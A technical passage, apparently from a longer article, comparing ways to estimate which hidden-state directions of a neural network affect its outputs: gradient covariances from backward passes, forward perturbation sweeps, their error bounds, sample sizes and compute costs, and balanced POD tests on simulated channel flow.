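The division in step 5 corrects for double counting. If N = 2 and T = 2, there are six equally likely pairs of time and lag. Two pairs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), lead to final time 1, while only (0, 0) leads to final time 0. Backward passes therefore start twice as often from time 1 as from time 0, and each pass from time 1 yields two gradients. Without the division, each of these gradients would have twice the weight of the one from time 0.

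The procedure is simpler when the distribution of states and future inputs is the same at every step. One samples short runs of T steps, backpropagates from the last output of each and keeps all T gradients. Otto and colleagues give the example of a system that has settled onto an attractor and receives no input. A recurrent network in the middle of a long text may nearly meet this condition, but one that has just received a cue does not. An analysis of the state right after the cue must therefore discard the gradients from later states. In a feedforward network, the intermediate gradients belong to different layers, so each backward pass supplies one sample for every layer's covariance.

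The gradients from one pass are correlated because they share a weighting and a stretch of trajectory. A hundred passes that return 50 gradients each therefore provide less information than 5,000 independent samples.

Steps 3 and 4 take one call in an automatic-differentiation library. PyTorch's `torch.autograd.grad`, for example, accepts the output y(t+τ), the weighting η and a list of hidden states, and returns the gradient with respect to each hidden state. The forward run must keep its computation graph intact. Training code for long sequences often cuts the graph at intervals to save memory, which stops gradients from flowing past the cuts. *Covariance balancing model reduction* lists two drawbacks of the method, which are that it requires the full model and adjoint simulations. The library removes the second drawback for anyone who has the network's weights, but someone who can only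 query a model remotely can't meet either requirement.

One can also inject a fresh random weighting at every output step in the same call, as in the table of signs. This is efficient for the starting state, since one gradient covers the full horizon and its expected outer product is still JᵀJ. But in a run of T steps, the gradient with respect to h(t) includes only the T−t outputs from step t onward. Keeping the gradients from every step would therefore mix T different covariances and overweight immediate effects, so one should keep only the gradient at the start of each window.

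### What the two theorems guarantee

Otto and colleagues designed CoBRAS to compress the state. Suppose that a projection P of rank r replaces h with Ph and discards the rest. The best prediction of the outputs from Ph and the inputs, in the mean-square sense, is the average output over all the states that share the same Ph. With S = E[hhᵀ] as the state covariance, Theorem 2.2 of Otto and colleagues bounds the mean squared error of that prediction by

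C · trace[G(I − P)S(I − P)ᵀ].

The trace is the mean squared size of the discarded part, weighted by how sensitive the outputs are to each direction. Discarding a direction does little harm if the states hardly vary along it or if the outputs hardly respond to it.

The proof uses the Poincaré inequality for Gaussian variables, which states that if x is a standard normal variable, the variance of f(x) is at most the mean of f′(x)². A function with small mean squared derivatives along the discarded directions therefore cannot vary much along them over the distribution of states.

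The theorem requires that, for any given inputs, the states follow a Gaussian distribution with a positive-definite covariance, and that the outputs have continuous derivatives. The constant C limits how far the spread of states for given inputs can exceed their overall spread, and it equals 1 when states and inputs are jointly Gaussian. Trained networks generally break these conditions. For example, a rectified linear unit sets every negative value to zero, so its activations concentrate at zero, where its derivative jumps. Otto and colleagues think that similar bounds probably hold for many other distributions. For a trained network, the theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work but does not guarantee a bound on its error.

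Theorem 2.3 gives a projection P that minimizes the trace among all projections of rank r. If S = XXᵀ and G = YYᵀ, then P = ΦΨᵀ, where Φ and Ψ are computed from the SVD of YᵀX by the same formulas as in balanced POD. The minimum is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. The result is purely algebraic, so it needs no Gaussian assumption and holds for matrices estimated from samples.

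But the projection that minimises the error bound need not minimise the error. Zahm and colleagues use a sum of sine waves, each depending on its own variable, to show how badly this projection can perform. For example, suppose f = sin(x₁) + ⅓sin(9x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The slow wave contributes about 0.43 to the variance of f and the fast one about 0.06. Their mean squared derivatives are about 0.57 and 4.5, so a method that keeps only the direction with the largest mean squared derivative keeps x₂ and discards most of the variation. For linear functions, Zahm and colleagues find that the bound equals the true error. The gradient covariance is reliable to the extent that the outputs change smoothly over the range in which the states vary.

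Neither theorem guarantees that a smaller network running on its own will stay accurate. The prediction in Theorem 2.2 is an average over outputs of the full network, whereas the guarantee for linear systems applies to the reduced model itself.

An observability analysis uses G without S. If S is the identity, meaning the states vary equally in all directions, the leading eigenvectors of G minimise the bound, and the minimum is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. Hidden states almost never vary equally, so an analysis of G alone finds the directions in which perturbing the state would change the outputs, which are not necessarily the ones that minimise the bound.

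### How many gradients are enough

The number of samples needed to estimate G accurately depends largely on the effective rank of G, which is its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue. The effective rank is n if all n eigenvalues are equal, but at most 2 if each eigenvalue is half the one before, however wide the network. Otto and colleagues cite results from random matrix theory showing that, when the effective rank is low, the number of samples needed does not depend on n.

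Accuracy here is relative to the largest eigenvalue, so an error of 5% leaves an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller undetermined. The effective rank also does not give the number of directions to keep. With one eigenvalue of 1 and 99 of 0.01, the effective rank is about 2, but the 99 weak directions together account for about half of the trace.

By Constantine and Gleich's bound, a relative error of ε in G is achievable with a number of independent gradients proportional to log(n)/ε² times the ratio of the largest possible squared gradient length to the largest eigenvalue of G. The trace of G is the mean squared length of the gradients, so this ratio equals the effective rank if all gradients are equally long. If a few contexts produce much longer gradients than the rest, the bound is much higher. The width has little influence, since going from 4,096 units to 8,192 raises the logarithm by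 only 8%.

Estimating the subspace is harder than estimating the matrix when neighbouring eigenvalues are close. Constantine and Gleich measure the error by the sine of the largest principal angle between the true and estimated subspaces. For small ε, this error is at most 4ε times the largest eigenvalue, divided by the gap between eigenvalues r and r+1. If the gap is ten times smaller, the same guarantee needs a hundred times as many gradients. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) therefore recommends choosing r at the largest gap. A rule such as Hamadouche and Hussain's 99.99% threshold may cut between two nearly equal eigenvalues, and a new sample could then give a noticeably different subspace. This matters most for interpreting the directions. Output accuracy drops only slightly, because directions with nearly equal eigenvalues affect the outputs about equally.

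As a rule of thumb, Constantine and Gleich suggest αk·log(n) gradients, where k is the number of eigenvalues of interest and α lies between 2 and 10. With natural logarithms, ten eigenvalues in a network of 4,096 units would take about 170 to 830 gradients. They derived the rule for a single output, and random weightings add noise, so the upper end is safer. To check the result, they resample the gradients with replacement, recompute the subspace each time and measure how far it moves. This check cannot reveal a region of the state space that the original samples missed.

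Zahm and colleagues tested sample sizes on a simulated diffusion problem with 3,252 parameters. About 30 sampled Jacobians gave a good projection when the problem had 168 or 1,691 outputs, but with two outputs it took at least 400. Each Jacobian contains one gradient per output, so 30 Jacobians with 168 outputs contain 5,040 gradients, while 400 with two outputs contain 800. With random projections, each backward pass uses a new context instead of another output from the same context.

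### The mean Jacobian

Averaging J gives a different result from averaging JᵀJ. Suppose a network has one hidden unit h and output y = u·h, where the input u is +1 half the time and −1 otherwise. The Jacobian with respect to h is u, so its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1. Changing h by 0.1 always changes the output by 0.1 in magnitude, but the mean Jacobian is the same as if the unit had no effect.

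In general,

E[JᵀJ] = J̄ᵀJ̄ + E[(J − J̄)ᵀ(J − J̄)],

where J̄ is the mean Jacobian. The gradient covariance contains the consistent part of the effect plus the part that varies from one context to another. Any direction that shows up in J̄ also shows up in G, but G may include many directions that J̄ misses.

The gradient covariance is the right choice for finding every direction that can change the outputs, or for showing that a direction is irrelevant. It discards sign, so only the mean Jacobian shows whether a push along v raises or lowers a given output. The mean Jacobian suits someone who plans to add the same vector to the hidden state in every context and wants the average result, or who wants one fixed linear map from hidden states to outputs, as in the Jacobian lens for language models. If vᵀGv is large and J̄v is close to zero, the direction matters but its effect depends on context.

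The random projections can supply both. Averaging the products ξgᵀ gives E[ξξᵀJ] = J̄, whereas averaging the gradients g alone gives zero because ξ has zero mean. This only requires storing each weighting ξ with its gradient, although the estimate of J̄ may be noisy when there are many outputs.

### Choosing the horizon, the inputs and the output

How much a longer horizon adds depends on whether the effect of a nudge fades or grows. If the effect shrinks by 10% per step, the first ten steps contribute about 88% of the eventual sum of squares, so extending the horizon soon makes little difference. On a model problem with three state variables, Otto and colleagues found similar prediction accuracy for all horizons of at least four sampling intervals. If the effect instead grows by 10% per step, the last ten steps of a hundred contribute about 85% of the total. The result then mostly describes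 the far end of the horizon, where the derivatives hold only for very small nudges. Giving later steps smaller weights in ξ limits their influence.

The input distribution determines how much each context contributes to G. Suppose a direction has a strong effect, with a squared derivative of 1, in one context out of a thousand and no effect elsewhere. It contributes only 0.001 to G, so a threshold on the eigenvalues may well remove it. A sample of 100 independent contexts would miss the effect about nine times out of ten. A finding that a direction does not matter therefore applies only to the input distribution that was sampled. Studying rare behaviour requires deliberately sampling the relevant inputs and computing a separate covariance for them.

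For a classifier or language model, the output could also be defined in several ways: as the logits, as the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them, or as the loss, which compares those probabilities with the correct answer. Raising all the logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a direction that does only this is observable in the logits but not in the probabilities. The probabilities also become less sensitive to the logits as the network becomes more confident. With two classes and equal logits, the derivative of either probability with respect to the gap between the logits has size 0.25. When the gap is 10, it is about 0.000045. A covariance based on probabilities therefore gives almost no weight to contexts in which the network is confident, while one based on logits treats confident and uncertain contexts alike.

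The loss on the correct answer is a single number, so it needs no random weighting. But its gradient nearly vanishes wherever the network assigns that answer a probability near 1, so the covariance mostly reflects the network's mistakes. An alternative is to draw the answer at random from the network's own probabilities q and backpropagate the loss on that answer. Up to sign, this is a random output projection whose weighting has zero mean and covariance R = diag(q) − qqᵀ. The resulting matrix, E[JᵀRJ], measures how much a small perturbation shifts the predicted distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Sampled answers are therefore suited to studying what changes the network's predictions, while logits are more useful for finding anything that could influence its scores.

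The number of directions that matter also depends on how much of the output one considers. In Zahm and colleagues' diffusion problem, the eigenvalues stayed nearly flat when the output was the entire solution, and PCA did about as well as the gradient method. When the output was the solution in a small central region, the eigenvalues fell quickly, and the gradient method needed 150 dimensions to reach an error of 0.0001, while PCA needed 300.

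## Operation counts: when backward passes are cheaper than forward perturbations

Nudging the hidden state and rerunning the network also gives an estimate of the observability Gramian, without derivatives. This takes at least one rollout per hidden unit, so the compute grows with the width n. The compute for the backward method grows with the number of outputs or, with random output projections, with the number of samples needed for the desired accuracy.

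### The forward perturbation sweep

Moore had already suggested estimating Gramians from simulated responses. Lall, Marsden and Glavaški developed the idea into a method for nonlinear systems in *A subspace approach to balanced truncation for model reduction* (2002). The method works with data from simulations or experiments, and engineers call the resulting matrix the empirical observability Gramian. With a single nudge size d, the calculation for a network has three steps:

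1. Run the network from h(0) and record the outputs y⁰(t).
2. For each hidden unit i, add d to that unit's starting value, rerun the network with the same inputs and record the outputs yⁱ(t).
3. For each pair of units, compute Wᵢⱼ = (1/d²) × the sum over t of (yⁱ(t) − y⁰(t))ᵀ(yʲ(t) − y⁰(t)).

This takes n + 1 rollouts. Each output difference, divided by d, approximates one column of the Jacobian J, so the result approximates JᵀJ. For a linear network, the approximation is exact for any d.

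In a nonlinear network, a two-sided version is more accurate. Boyacıoğlu and colleagues nudge each state variable up and down by the same amount ε, take the difference between the two runs, and divide the products of these differences by 4ε². For y = h³, the true derivative at h = 1 is 3. With a nudge of 0.1, the one-sided estimate is 3.31 and the two-sided one is 3.01. The two-sided version needs 2n rollouts. *Sensor Placement on a Cantilever Beam Using Observability Gramians* (2025) still describes it as the standard procedure for systems of ordinary differential equations.

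The full definition requires more computation because it repeats the sweep for several nudge sizes and several rotations of the coordinate axes, then averages the results. *emgr* (Himpe, 2016) describes a software toolbox that keeps only the original axes and their negatives. *Optimal PMU Placement for Power System Dynamic State Estimation* (2014) uses this toolbox to place sensors in a power grid, with nudges in both directions at four sizes from 0.25 to 1. That requires eight rollouts per state variable, or 32,768 for a state of 4,096 units, plus the unperturbed run.

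As Himpe explains, the original definition subtracts from each run's outputs their own average over time. This does not suit short horizons, because if a perturbation raises the output by the same amount at every step, subtracting the average removes the whole effect. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2016) avoid the problem in *Nonlinear Model Reduction in Power Systems* by subtracting the outputs of the unperturbed run instead. For a stable linear system over a long horizon, the average tends to zero and the choice makes no difference.

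The size of the nudge also needs care. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, points out that a small nudge increases rounding error and a large one increases approximation error. Rounding error matters in networks that run in low precision. In 16-bit bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a nudge that should raise a logit from 10 to 10.01 would usually appear to do nothing.

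JVPs need no step size. One JVP per hidden unit gives the exact columns of J, and the same sum of products gives the Gramian. *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025) estimates that a forward-mode evaluation takes about twice the time and memory of the function alone, because it computes both the function's value and the derivative. At that rate, 4,096 separate JVPs would take about as long as 8,192 rollouts. If the software computes the ordinary activations once and shares them among all the JVPs, the total falls to about 4,097 rollouts, the same as for a one-sided sweep. In both cases, the time still grows with n.

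### What a partial sweep leaves undetermined

Random weightings of the outputs work well for backward passes, reducing the number needed. Otto and colleagues prove that the number of forward perturbations can't be reduced in the same way, by nudging the state in a few random directions instead of along every unit.

Suppose the linear map from three hidden units to one output is F = (1, 2, 0). One VJP returns all three entries, while perturbing a single unit reveals only one. Raising unit 1 by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising unit 2 by 1 raises it by 2, which is consistent with F = (1, 2, c) for any c. The candidates (1, 2, 2.24) and (1, 2, −2.24) are nearly perpendicular, so two of the three perturbations don't determine even the approximate direction of F.

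Theorem 2.5 of Otto and colleagues generalises the example. Suppose a linear map of rank r acts on n dimensions, and we observe its outputs for s linearly independent input perturbations whose responses span r dimensions. The output-relevant subspaces consistent with these observations form a family with r(n − s) free parameters. If s ≤ n − r, two subspaces in this family can differ as much as any two subspaces of that dimension.

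With n = 4,096 and r = 10, a thousand forward perturbations leave 30,960 free parameters. After 4,086 perturbations, the candidate subspaces can still differ by the maximum amount, and only the 4,096th perturbation determines the right one. This is because a row of F can change by any vector perpendicular to all the tested perturbations without changing any observation. By contrast, ten VJPs with random output weights almost always span the subspace exactly.

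Random nudges to the hidden units determine a different subspace than backward passes do. Suppose three outputs depend on three units through the matrix J with rows (1, 2, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Almost any nudge changes the outputs by a nonzero multiple of (1, 1, 0), so a single forward run shows that the first two outputs move together and the third does not change. It does not show which units are responsible, because nudging unit 1 by 2 and nudging unit 2 by 1 give identical results. A backward pass with random output weights returns a multiple of (1, 2, 0), which identifies the units but not the outputs. In general, forward probes return combinations of the columns of J, which are directions in the output space, while backward probes return combinations of its rows, which are directions in the hidden state.

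Multiplying each response by the perturbation that caused it gives information about the hidden state. If v is a random vector with independent standard normal entries and g is the gradient of a single output, the average of (g·v)v is exactly g. *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* mentions this estimate as the basis of optimisers that avoid backpropagation. But each sample points along v, which is nearly perpendicular to g in n = 4,096 dimensions. The squared relative error after s samples is (n + 1)/s, so an error of 10% takes about 410,000 forward passes. Testing the units one by one takes 4,096 JVPs and has no sampling error.

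The theorem assumes nothing about the map except its rank. Fewer perturbations could be enough if we already knew that only a few units matter, or that all the relevant directions lie in a known small subspace. *Sensor Placement on a Cantilever Beam Using Observability Gramians* uses a similar shortcut, perturbing a vibrating beam along its natural mode shapes instead of point by point. The equivalent in a network would be to perturb only along the leading principal components. But as Otto and colleagues point out, the range of an empirical observability Gramian lies in the span of the sampled starting states. The shortcut would therefore miss any low-variance direction that affects the output, and finding such directions is a main reason for computing the Gramian.

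### The eigensystem realization algorithm

Some forward methods need far fewer runs because they do not compute directions in the hidden state. The eigensystem realization algorithm, introduced earlier as an alternative to balanced POD, needs one impulse-response run per input. A linear network with 4,096 hidden units and three inputs therefore needs three runs.

The eigensystem realization algorithm also saves work in building YᵀX, the matrix of snapshot products from balanced POD. The entry that pairs adjoint snapshot i with forward snapshot j depends only on i + j, so most entries are copies of others. With snapshots numbered 0 to 200 on each side, balanced POD computes 201 × 201 = 40,401 products, each over the full length of the state, while the eigensystem realization algorithm needs only 401 blocks. Ma and colleagues report that it builds the matrix in about 1% of the time balanced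 POD takes. The algorithm also works in laboratory experiments, where nobody can run an adjoint.

The algorithm cannot supply the adjoint modes. One proposal is to keep the forward snapshots and compute "pseudo-adjoint" modes from the balancing modes Φ as Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. Ma and colleagues find that the resulting models are not balanced and perform worse than those from balanced POD.

The three-unit linear network from the section on linear theory shows why the pseudo-adjoint substitute would also mislead an observability analysis. The substitute contains information only about where the state goes. The input drives unit 3 strongly, so the network's leading balancing mode is about (0.25, 0.15, 2.48). The pseudo-adjoint mode computed from that one mode is about (0.04, 0.02, 0.40), which gives unit 3 ten times the weight of unit 1. But the output does not depend on unit 3 at all, and the true adjoint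 mode is (2.48, 2.54, 0).

Both methods require more computation when there are many inputs and outputs. Yu and Chakravorty (2013), in *A Randomized Proper Orthogonal Decomposition Technique*, reduce this computation by simulating a random subset of the inputs and outputs. If the full response matrix contains l modes, and each mode appears in at least a fraction q of the columns, then (1/q)·log(l/β) random columns contain every mode with probability at least 1 − β. For ten modes that each appear in a tenth of the columns, about 70 columns are enough for a probability of 99%. If the rarest mode appears in only one column in a thousand, the number rises to about 6,900. Random output projections are less likely to miss a rare mode, because each one weights all the outputs and so includes some contribution from every mode.

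### The cost of one backward pass

Computing an output's gradient with respect to 4,096 hidden units takes as many operations as computing the output itself, up to an absolute constant factor. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* contrasts this with the guess that a gradient containing 4,096 numbers would take 4,096 times as many operations. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces the constant-factor observation to Phil Wolfe and its name, the cheap gradient principle, to Andreas Griewank.

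In 1983, Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a precise bound on the size of programs that compute a polynomial's partial derivatives by additions and multiplications. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* states the theorem, the smallest such program for all the partial derivatives is at most five times as large as the smallest one for the polynomial itself, regardless of the number of variables.

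Neural networks also use operations such as exponentials and rectified linear units. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) bounds the computation needed for backpropagation through programs that include them. Backpropagation evaluates each elementary operation together with its local derivatives, then performs one multiplication and one addition for each of the operation's arguments. Dividing this work by the work of evaluating the operation alone gives a ratio for each operation, and backpropagation takes at most the largest of these ratios times the work of the original program. Forward-mode differentiation repeats the multiplications and additions for every input variable to compute the full gradient, so its bound grows with the number of inputs.

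*DiffSharp* (2015), which presents an automatic-differentiation library, cites a textbook by Griewank and Andrea Walther for the claim that the constant is typically at most 3. In its own timings on a standard test function from thermodynamics, the ratio approached 2 as the number of variables grew. Both figures include the forward evaluation, so the backward part alone takes the equivalent of one to two forward evaluations. The timings are more than a decade old and involve no network layers, so they support only the order of magnitude. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) expects a backward pass to require more computing resources than a forward derivative pass because it reverses the flow of data and needs a record of every intermediate result.

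For a network, one can also compare forward and backward passes by counting matrix products. In the forward pass, a dense layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix. In training, the backward pass does two products of similar size, one for the gradient of the layer's input and one for the gradient of the weights, so a common estimate is that it takes as much computation as two forward passes. An observability analysis keeps the weights fixed and needs only the gradient of the hidden state. If the software skips the weight gradients, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, as Otto and colleagues expect in most applications. Counting it as two forward passes therefore leaves a margin for overheads.

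### Memory and batching

The backward pass uses the intermediate states of the forward run in reverse order, so the software must store or recompute them. For a recurrent network with 4,096 hidden units and 100 steps, the hidden states alone are 409,600 numbers, or about 1.6 megabytes at four bytes each. The memory grows in proportion to n times T and to the number of contexts in a batch, so a thousand contexts take 1.6 gigabytes. Most networks also compute several other vectors at each step, which multiplies the total. *Differentiable Programming for Plasma Physics* (2026) notes that in multi-dimensional fluid and kinetic simulations, the stored states can often exceed the memory of a graphics processor.

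*Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) notes that forward-mode differentiation stores nothing along the way, so its memory use stays constant however long the rollout. A perturbation sweep needs even less memory because it carries only the state and records the outputs.

Checkpointing is the usual way to reduce the memory a backward pass needs. The software stores the state at only a few steps and, during the backward pass, reruns the network from the nearest stored state to recover the missing ones, which leaves the gradient unchanged. *Differentiable Programming for Plasma Physics* states that a good choice of checkpoints makes memory proportional to √T instead of T and requires at most one more forward evaluation. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) gives the typical extra computation as a factor of 1.5 to 2.

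*Per Astronomix ad Astra* (2026), which describes a simulator for astrophysical fluids, gives a formula for the trade-off between storing states and recomputing them. With c stored states, or checkpoints, and each step run at most k times including the first run, one can reverse a rollout of up to (c + k)!/(c!·k!) steps. If each step may run twice, 13 checkpoints are enough for a 100-step rollout, since they cover up to 105 steps. If each may run three times, seven checkpoints cover 120 steps and ten cover 286.

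*Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* approximates the operators in the backward pass to reduce both memory and computation, which makes the gradient inexact. This is riskier than checkpointing for an observability analysis, because an error in the operators could bias every snapshot in the same direction, and averaging more snapshots would not remove that bias.

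Batching speeds up both methods. Several VJPs in the same context can share one forward run and its stored states, so s backward passes require one forward run plus s backward runs. With checkpointing, they can share the recomputed states too. A perturbation sweep can process many nudged states as one batch. Graphics processors compute one product of two large matrices much faster than many matrix-vector products, so a sweep of 4,097 rollouts takes much less than 4,097 times as long as one rollout. Ratios of elapsed times can therefore differ greatly from ratios of operation counts, and for a small network that leaves the processor mostly idle, the difference between 20 passes and 200 may be barely noticeable.

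### The counts for one context

The table below compares the methods for one starting state and input sequence. The unit is one rollout, and a backward pass counts as two. The exact backward method runs one VJP for each output at each step. The last column uses 50 random output projections, and the expected outer product of their gradients is the Gramian.

| Network and outputs | One-sided forward sweep | Exact Jacobian by VJPs | 50 random projections |
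|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4,096; 10 outputs at the last step | 4,097 | 21 | 101 |
| n = 4,096; 10 outputs at each of 100 steps | 4,097 | 2,001 | 101 |
| n = 4,096; 50,000 outputs at the last step | 4,097 | 100,001 | 101 |
| n = 64; 64 outputs at the last step | 65 | 129 | 101 |

With ten final outputs, as in a digit classifier, the exact backward method needs about 1/200 as many operations as the sweep. Random projections would be a mistake here because they need five times as many operations as the exact method and give only an approximate answer.

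Ten outputs at each of 100 steps give 1,000 derivatives to backpropagate, and the exact method takes about half as much computation as the sweep. The figure of 2,001 is an overestimate, since a backward pass from step 10 covers only ten steps. Counting the actual lengths gives about 1,011. If the network were linear with constant matrices, ten backward runs would be enough and the total would fall to 21.

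The third row resembles a language model that outputs a score for every token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Computing an exact Jacobian with backward passes here takes more than twenty times as many operations as the forward sweep. The fourth row describes a small network with as many outputs as hidden units, where the forward sweep takes the fewest operations of any method.

The exact columns follow the usual textbook rule. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recommends forward mode for functions with more outputs than inputs and reverse mode for functions with more inputs than outputs. Its operation counts for a chain of layers show why, since they are proportional to the width of the first layer in forward mode and of the last layer in reverse mode. In an observability analysis, the inputs are the n hidden units and the outputs are the pT numbers recorded over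 the horizon. A backward pass takes as much compute as two rollouts here, so the break-even point is pT = n/2 instead of n. It would be pT = n if a backward pass took only as much compute as a forward pass, or if the sweep were two-sided.

This rule does not apply to random projections, because they estimate the Gramian without computing the whole Jacobian. They need fewer rollouts than a one-sided sweep only when the number of samples s is less than n/2. In the language-model row, 50 samples take 101 rollouts even though n and p are both in the thousands, but 50 samples may not be enough.

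### Comparing methods at the same accuracy

Comparing 101 rollouts with 4,097 is fair only if the two methods find the subspace equally well. Within a context, the sweep and the exact Jacobian have no sampling error, while the random projections have one whose size depends on the eigenvalues of the Gramian.

Suppose that the Gramian has exactly ten nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to 1. Ten random projections are enough to span the ten-dimensional subspace exactly, but even 50 are too few to rank the directions inside it. By the standard formula for random covariance matrices, the ten eigenvalue estimates from 50 projections would spread from roughly (1 − √0.2)² to (1 + √0.2)², or from about 0.3 to 2.1. An analyst could easily conclude that the top direction is seven times as important as the bottom one, although the two are equally important.

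A flat spectrum with many directions requires more projections. If 1,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, each random projection adds one dimension, so 50 of them capture 5% of the total. Capturing 90% takes 900 projections and 1,801 rollouts, still less than half as many as the sweep. If 3,000 eigenvalues are equal, capturing 90% takes 2,700 projections and 5,401 rollouts, so the sweep takes fewer rollouts and is also exact. The large savings in the last column of the table therefore require eigenvalues that fall quickly.

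One can fix a tolerance for the largest principal angle, add projections until the subspaces from two independent sets of samples agree within that tolerance, and then count the passes. The same tolerance should apply to the forward sweep, because its perturbations also introduce errors.

The comparison changes again when the aim is to estimate the gradient covariance over many contexts. Each new context needs its own forward run, so one random projection takes the compute of three rollouts. One projection in each of 50 contexts takes 150 rollouts, while a full sweep in each takes 204,850. The compute for a single sweep would cover one random projection in each of 1,365 contexts, or exact Jacobians for ten final outputs in each of 195. A sweep is exact for its own context but gives no information about the others. If the relevant directions vary a lot between contexts, it may therefore estimate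 the average less accurately than noisy projections from a thousand contexts.

How to divide a compute budget between contexts and outputs depends on which varies more. With ten final outputs, an exact Jacobian takes 2.1 rollouts per gradient, and a random projection in a new context takes 3. If the Jacobian hardly changes between contexts, exact Jacobians are the better choice. Otherwise, random projections are usually worth the extra compute because they cover more contexts.

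### When forward methods are preferable

For a network with a few dozen hidden units, a sweep of forward perturbations is simple, takes little compute and is easy to check, so there is little reason to use anything else. For a linear state-space layer, one can often solve for the Gramian directly, without either perturbations or backward passes.

Some models have no useful derivatives. A unit that outputs 0 or 1 depending on a threshold has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and so does a step that rounds activations to whole numbers. Backpropagation through such a unit returns zeros unless the software substitutes an artificial derivative, but a perturbation large enough to cross the threshold changes the unit's output. A perturbation sweep only requires setting the hidden state and rerunning the model. This is not possible with a commercial model that only takes and returns text, because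 the user cannot access the hidden state.

*On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) compares perturbation methods with forward-mode differentiation, which computes Jacobian-vector products (JVPs), for training. It finds JVPs better in theory because they are exact, but recommends perturbations for black-box models, software without proper JVP support and devices with very little memory. The same considerations apply to measuring a Gramian. A naive implementation of JVPs can lose the memory advantage and take longer than the perturbations it replaces.

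Limited memory alone is a weaker reason to avoid backward passes, since checkpointing usually at most doubles the computation, while the sweep in the table's first row multiplies it by about 200. Limited memory decides the choice only when the model barely fits in memory for a single forward run, or when n is small enough that the two methods have similar operation counts.

Forward perturbations make the most sense when we care about large changes of the state, because a sweep can use nudges of whatever size matters in practice. In the earlier example, a unit needs a push of 0.1 to switch on. If y = max(0, h − 0.1) and h = 0, the gradient is zero, but a sweep at the four sizes from the power-grid example, in both directions, gives a mean squared effect per unit of nudge of about 0.32.

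Qi and colleagues make this argument for power grids. They point out that a Gramian computed from a linearised model is valid only near one operating point, while the empirical version reflects the nonlinear dynamics over the whole range of the nudges. They tested it on a simulated grid that combines a system of 16 generators with one of 50, and report that reduced models built this way were more accurate than those from the linearised Gramian and about as fast to run. However, they compared it with only a single linearisation, so the test does not show that large nudges are better than gradients sampled along trajectories. A gradient covariance averages over many states and would also detect the threshold unit, provided that the network sometimes reaches states with h above 0.1.

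Large nudges also require choices that gradients don't. Otto and colleagues call the choice of impulses ambiguous, because different sizes and directions can give different Gramians and the theory does not determine which to use. Qi and colleagues first divide each state variable by its steady value, so that a nudge of 0.25 means a quarter of that value. This doesn't work for a network in which many units are exactly zero. One could instead scale each unit by its standard deviation, but nudging one unit by that much while holding the others fixed may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

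Backward passes can first reduce 4,096 dimensions to a few dozen candidate directions. Testing those candidates with large forward perturbations then takes a few dozen rollouts instead of thousands. The test can correct the ranking of the candidates, but it cannot recover a direction that the gradients missed, such as the direction of a threshold unit that stayed off in every sampled context.

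## Numerical experiments on simulated physical systems

Researchers have tested adjoint-snapshot directions in simulated physical systems by measuring how well a small model predicts when it keeps only those directions, and by checking whether steering the simulation along them changes the output. The small model has to reproduce how the state moves as well as how the state affects the output, so it can predict poorly even when its directions are right. A trained network may also have more output-relevant directions than a fluid, because viscosity damps fine detail in a fluid and a network may have no equivalent.

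### Channel flow

Ilak and Rowley tested balanced POD on flow between two parallel walls, using equations linearised around the steady flow. In their tests, every small disturbance eventually dies out, but some first grow a great deal. A useful small model has to reproduce that temporary growth.

Their first disturbance was a single wave that repeated along and across the channel. The simulation had 33,280 state variables, but a single wave can be treated as a one-dimensional problem with 65 grid modes. This problem is small enough to compute balanced truncation exactly, so they could measure how much accuracy balanced POD loses.

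The output was the whole flow field, reduced by output projection to either four or eight numbers. Four projected outputs kept 98.3% of the energy and eight kept 99.9%. As the small model gained modes, the error of balanced POD fell at about the same rate as that of exact balanced truncation until it reached a floor. The floor comes from the part of the output that the projection discarded, so it is lower with eight outputs than with four. The error barely fell after about eight modes with four outputs, and after about ten modes with eight outputs.

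Balanced POD got roughly as many Hankel singular values right as there were projected outputs, although Ilak and Rowley knew of no proof that this must happen. With four outputs, the sixth balancing mode was visibly wrong, but this hardly affected the predictions because that mode contributes little to them. The error would matter to someone interpreting the mode, so accurate predictions don't show that every direction in the model can be trusted.

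Ordinary POD (PCA applied to the flow snapshots) needed ten modes to match a balanced model of the same size built with four projected outputs. With eight modes, it captured the energy growth but got the timing of the oscillations wrong. A balanced model with only two modes reproduced the frequency at which the flow responds most strongly.

The second disturbance, simulated with 133,120 state variables, was a localised force in the middle of the channel. Here the POD modes that mattered were far down the ranking by energy, so their energy alone could not have identified them. A model with the first nine modes behaved almost exactly like one with the first three. Adding the tenth mode (0.025% of the energy) improved the predictions a lot, as did adding the seventeenth (0.0074%).

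A balanced model with three modes captured the growth in energy well, except at the very start. Over the whole response, POD began to match balanced POD with ten projected outputs only at around 30 modes. Beyond that, POD did better because its error has no lower limit set by an output projection.

Ilak and Rowley found that the first three POD modes and the first three balancing modes spanned virtually the same subspace. The large difference in performance therefore came mostly from the adjoint modes, which the balanced model uses to compute its coordinates from the full state, whereas POD uses the same modes to compute its coordinates and to rebuild the state. The role of the adjoint modes is the experiment's most informative result for an observability analysis, since the forward runs gave both methods nearly the same directions and only the backward runs showed which features of the state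 to measure.

The balanced models were also more accurate when the Reynolds number (a measure of how weak viscosity is relative to the fluid's momentum) changed. Ilak and Rowley computed modes at a Reynolds number of 2,000 and reused them at 3,000. A POD model with 17 modes became unstable, while the three-mode balanced model stayed close to the full simulation. But that simulation was linear, and the linearised equations may describe the real flow poorly at higher Reynolds numbers.

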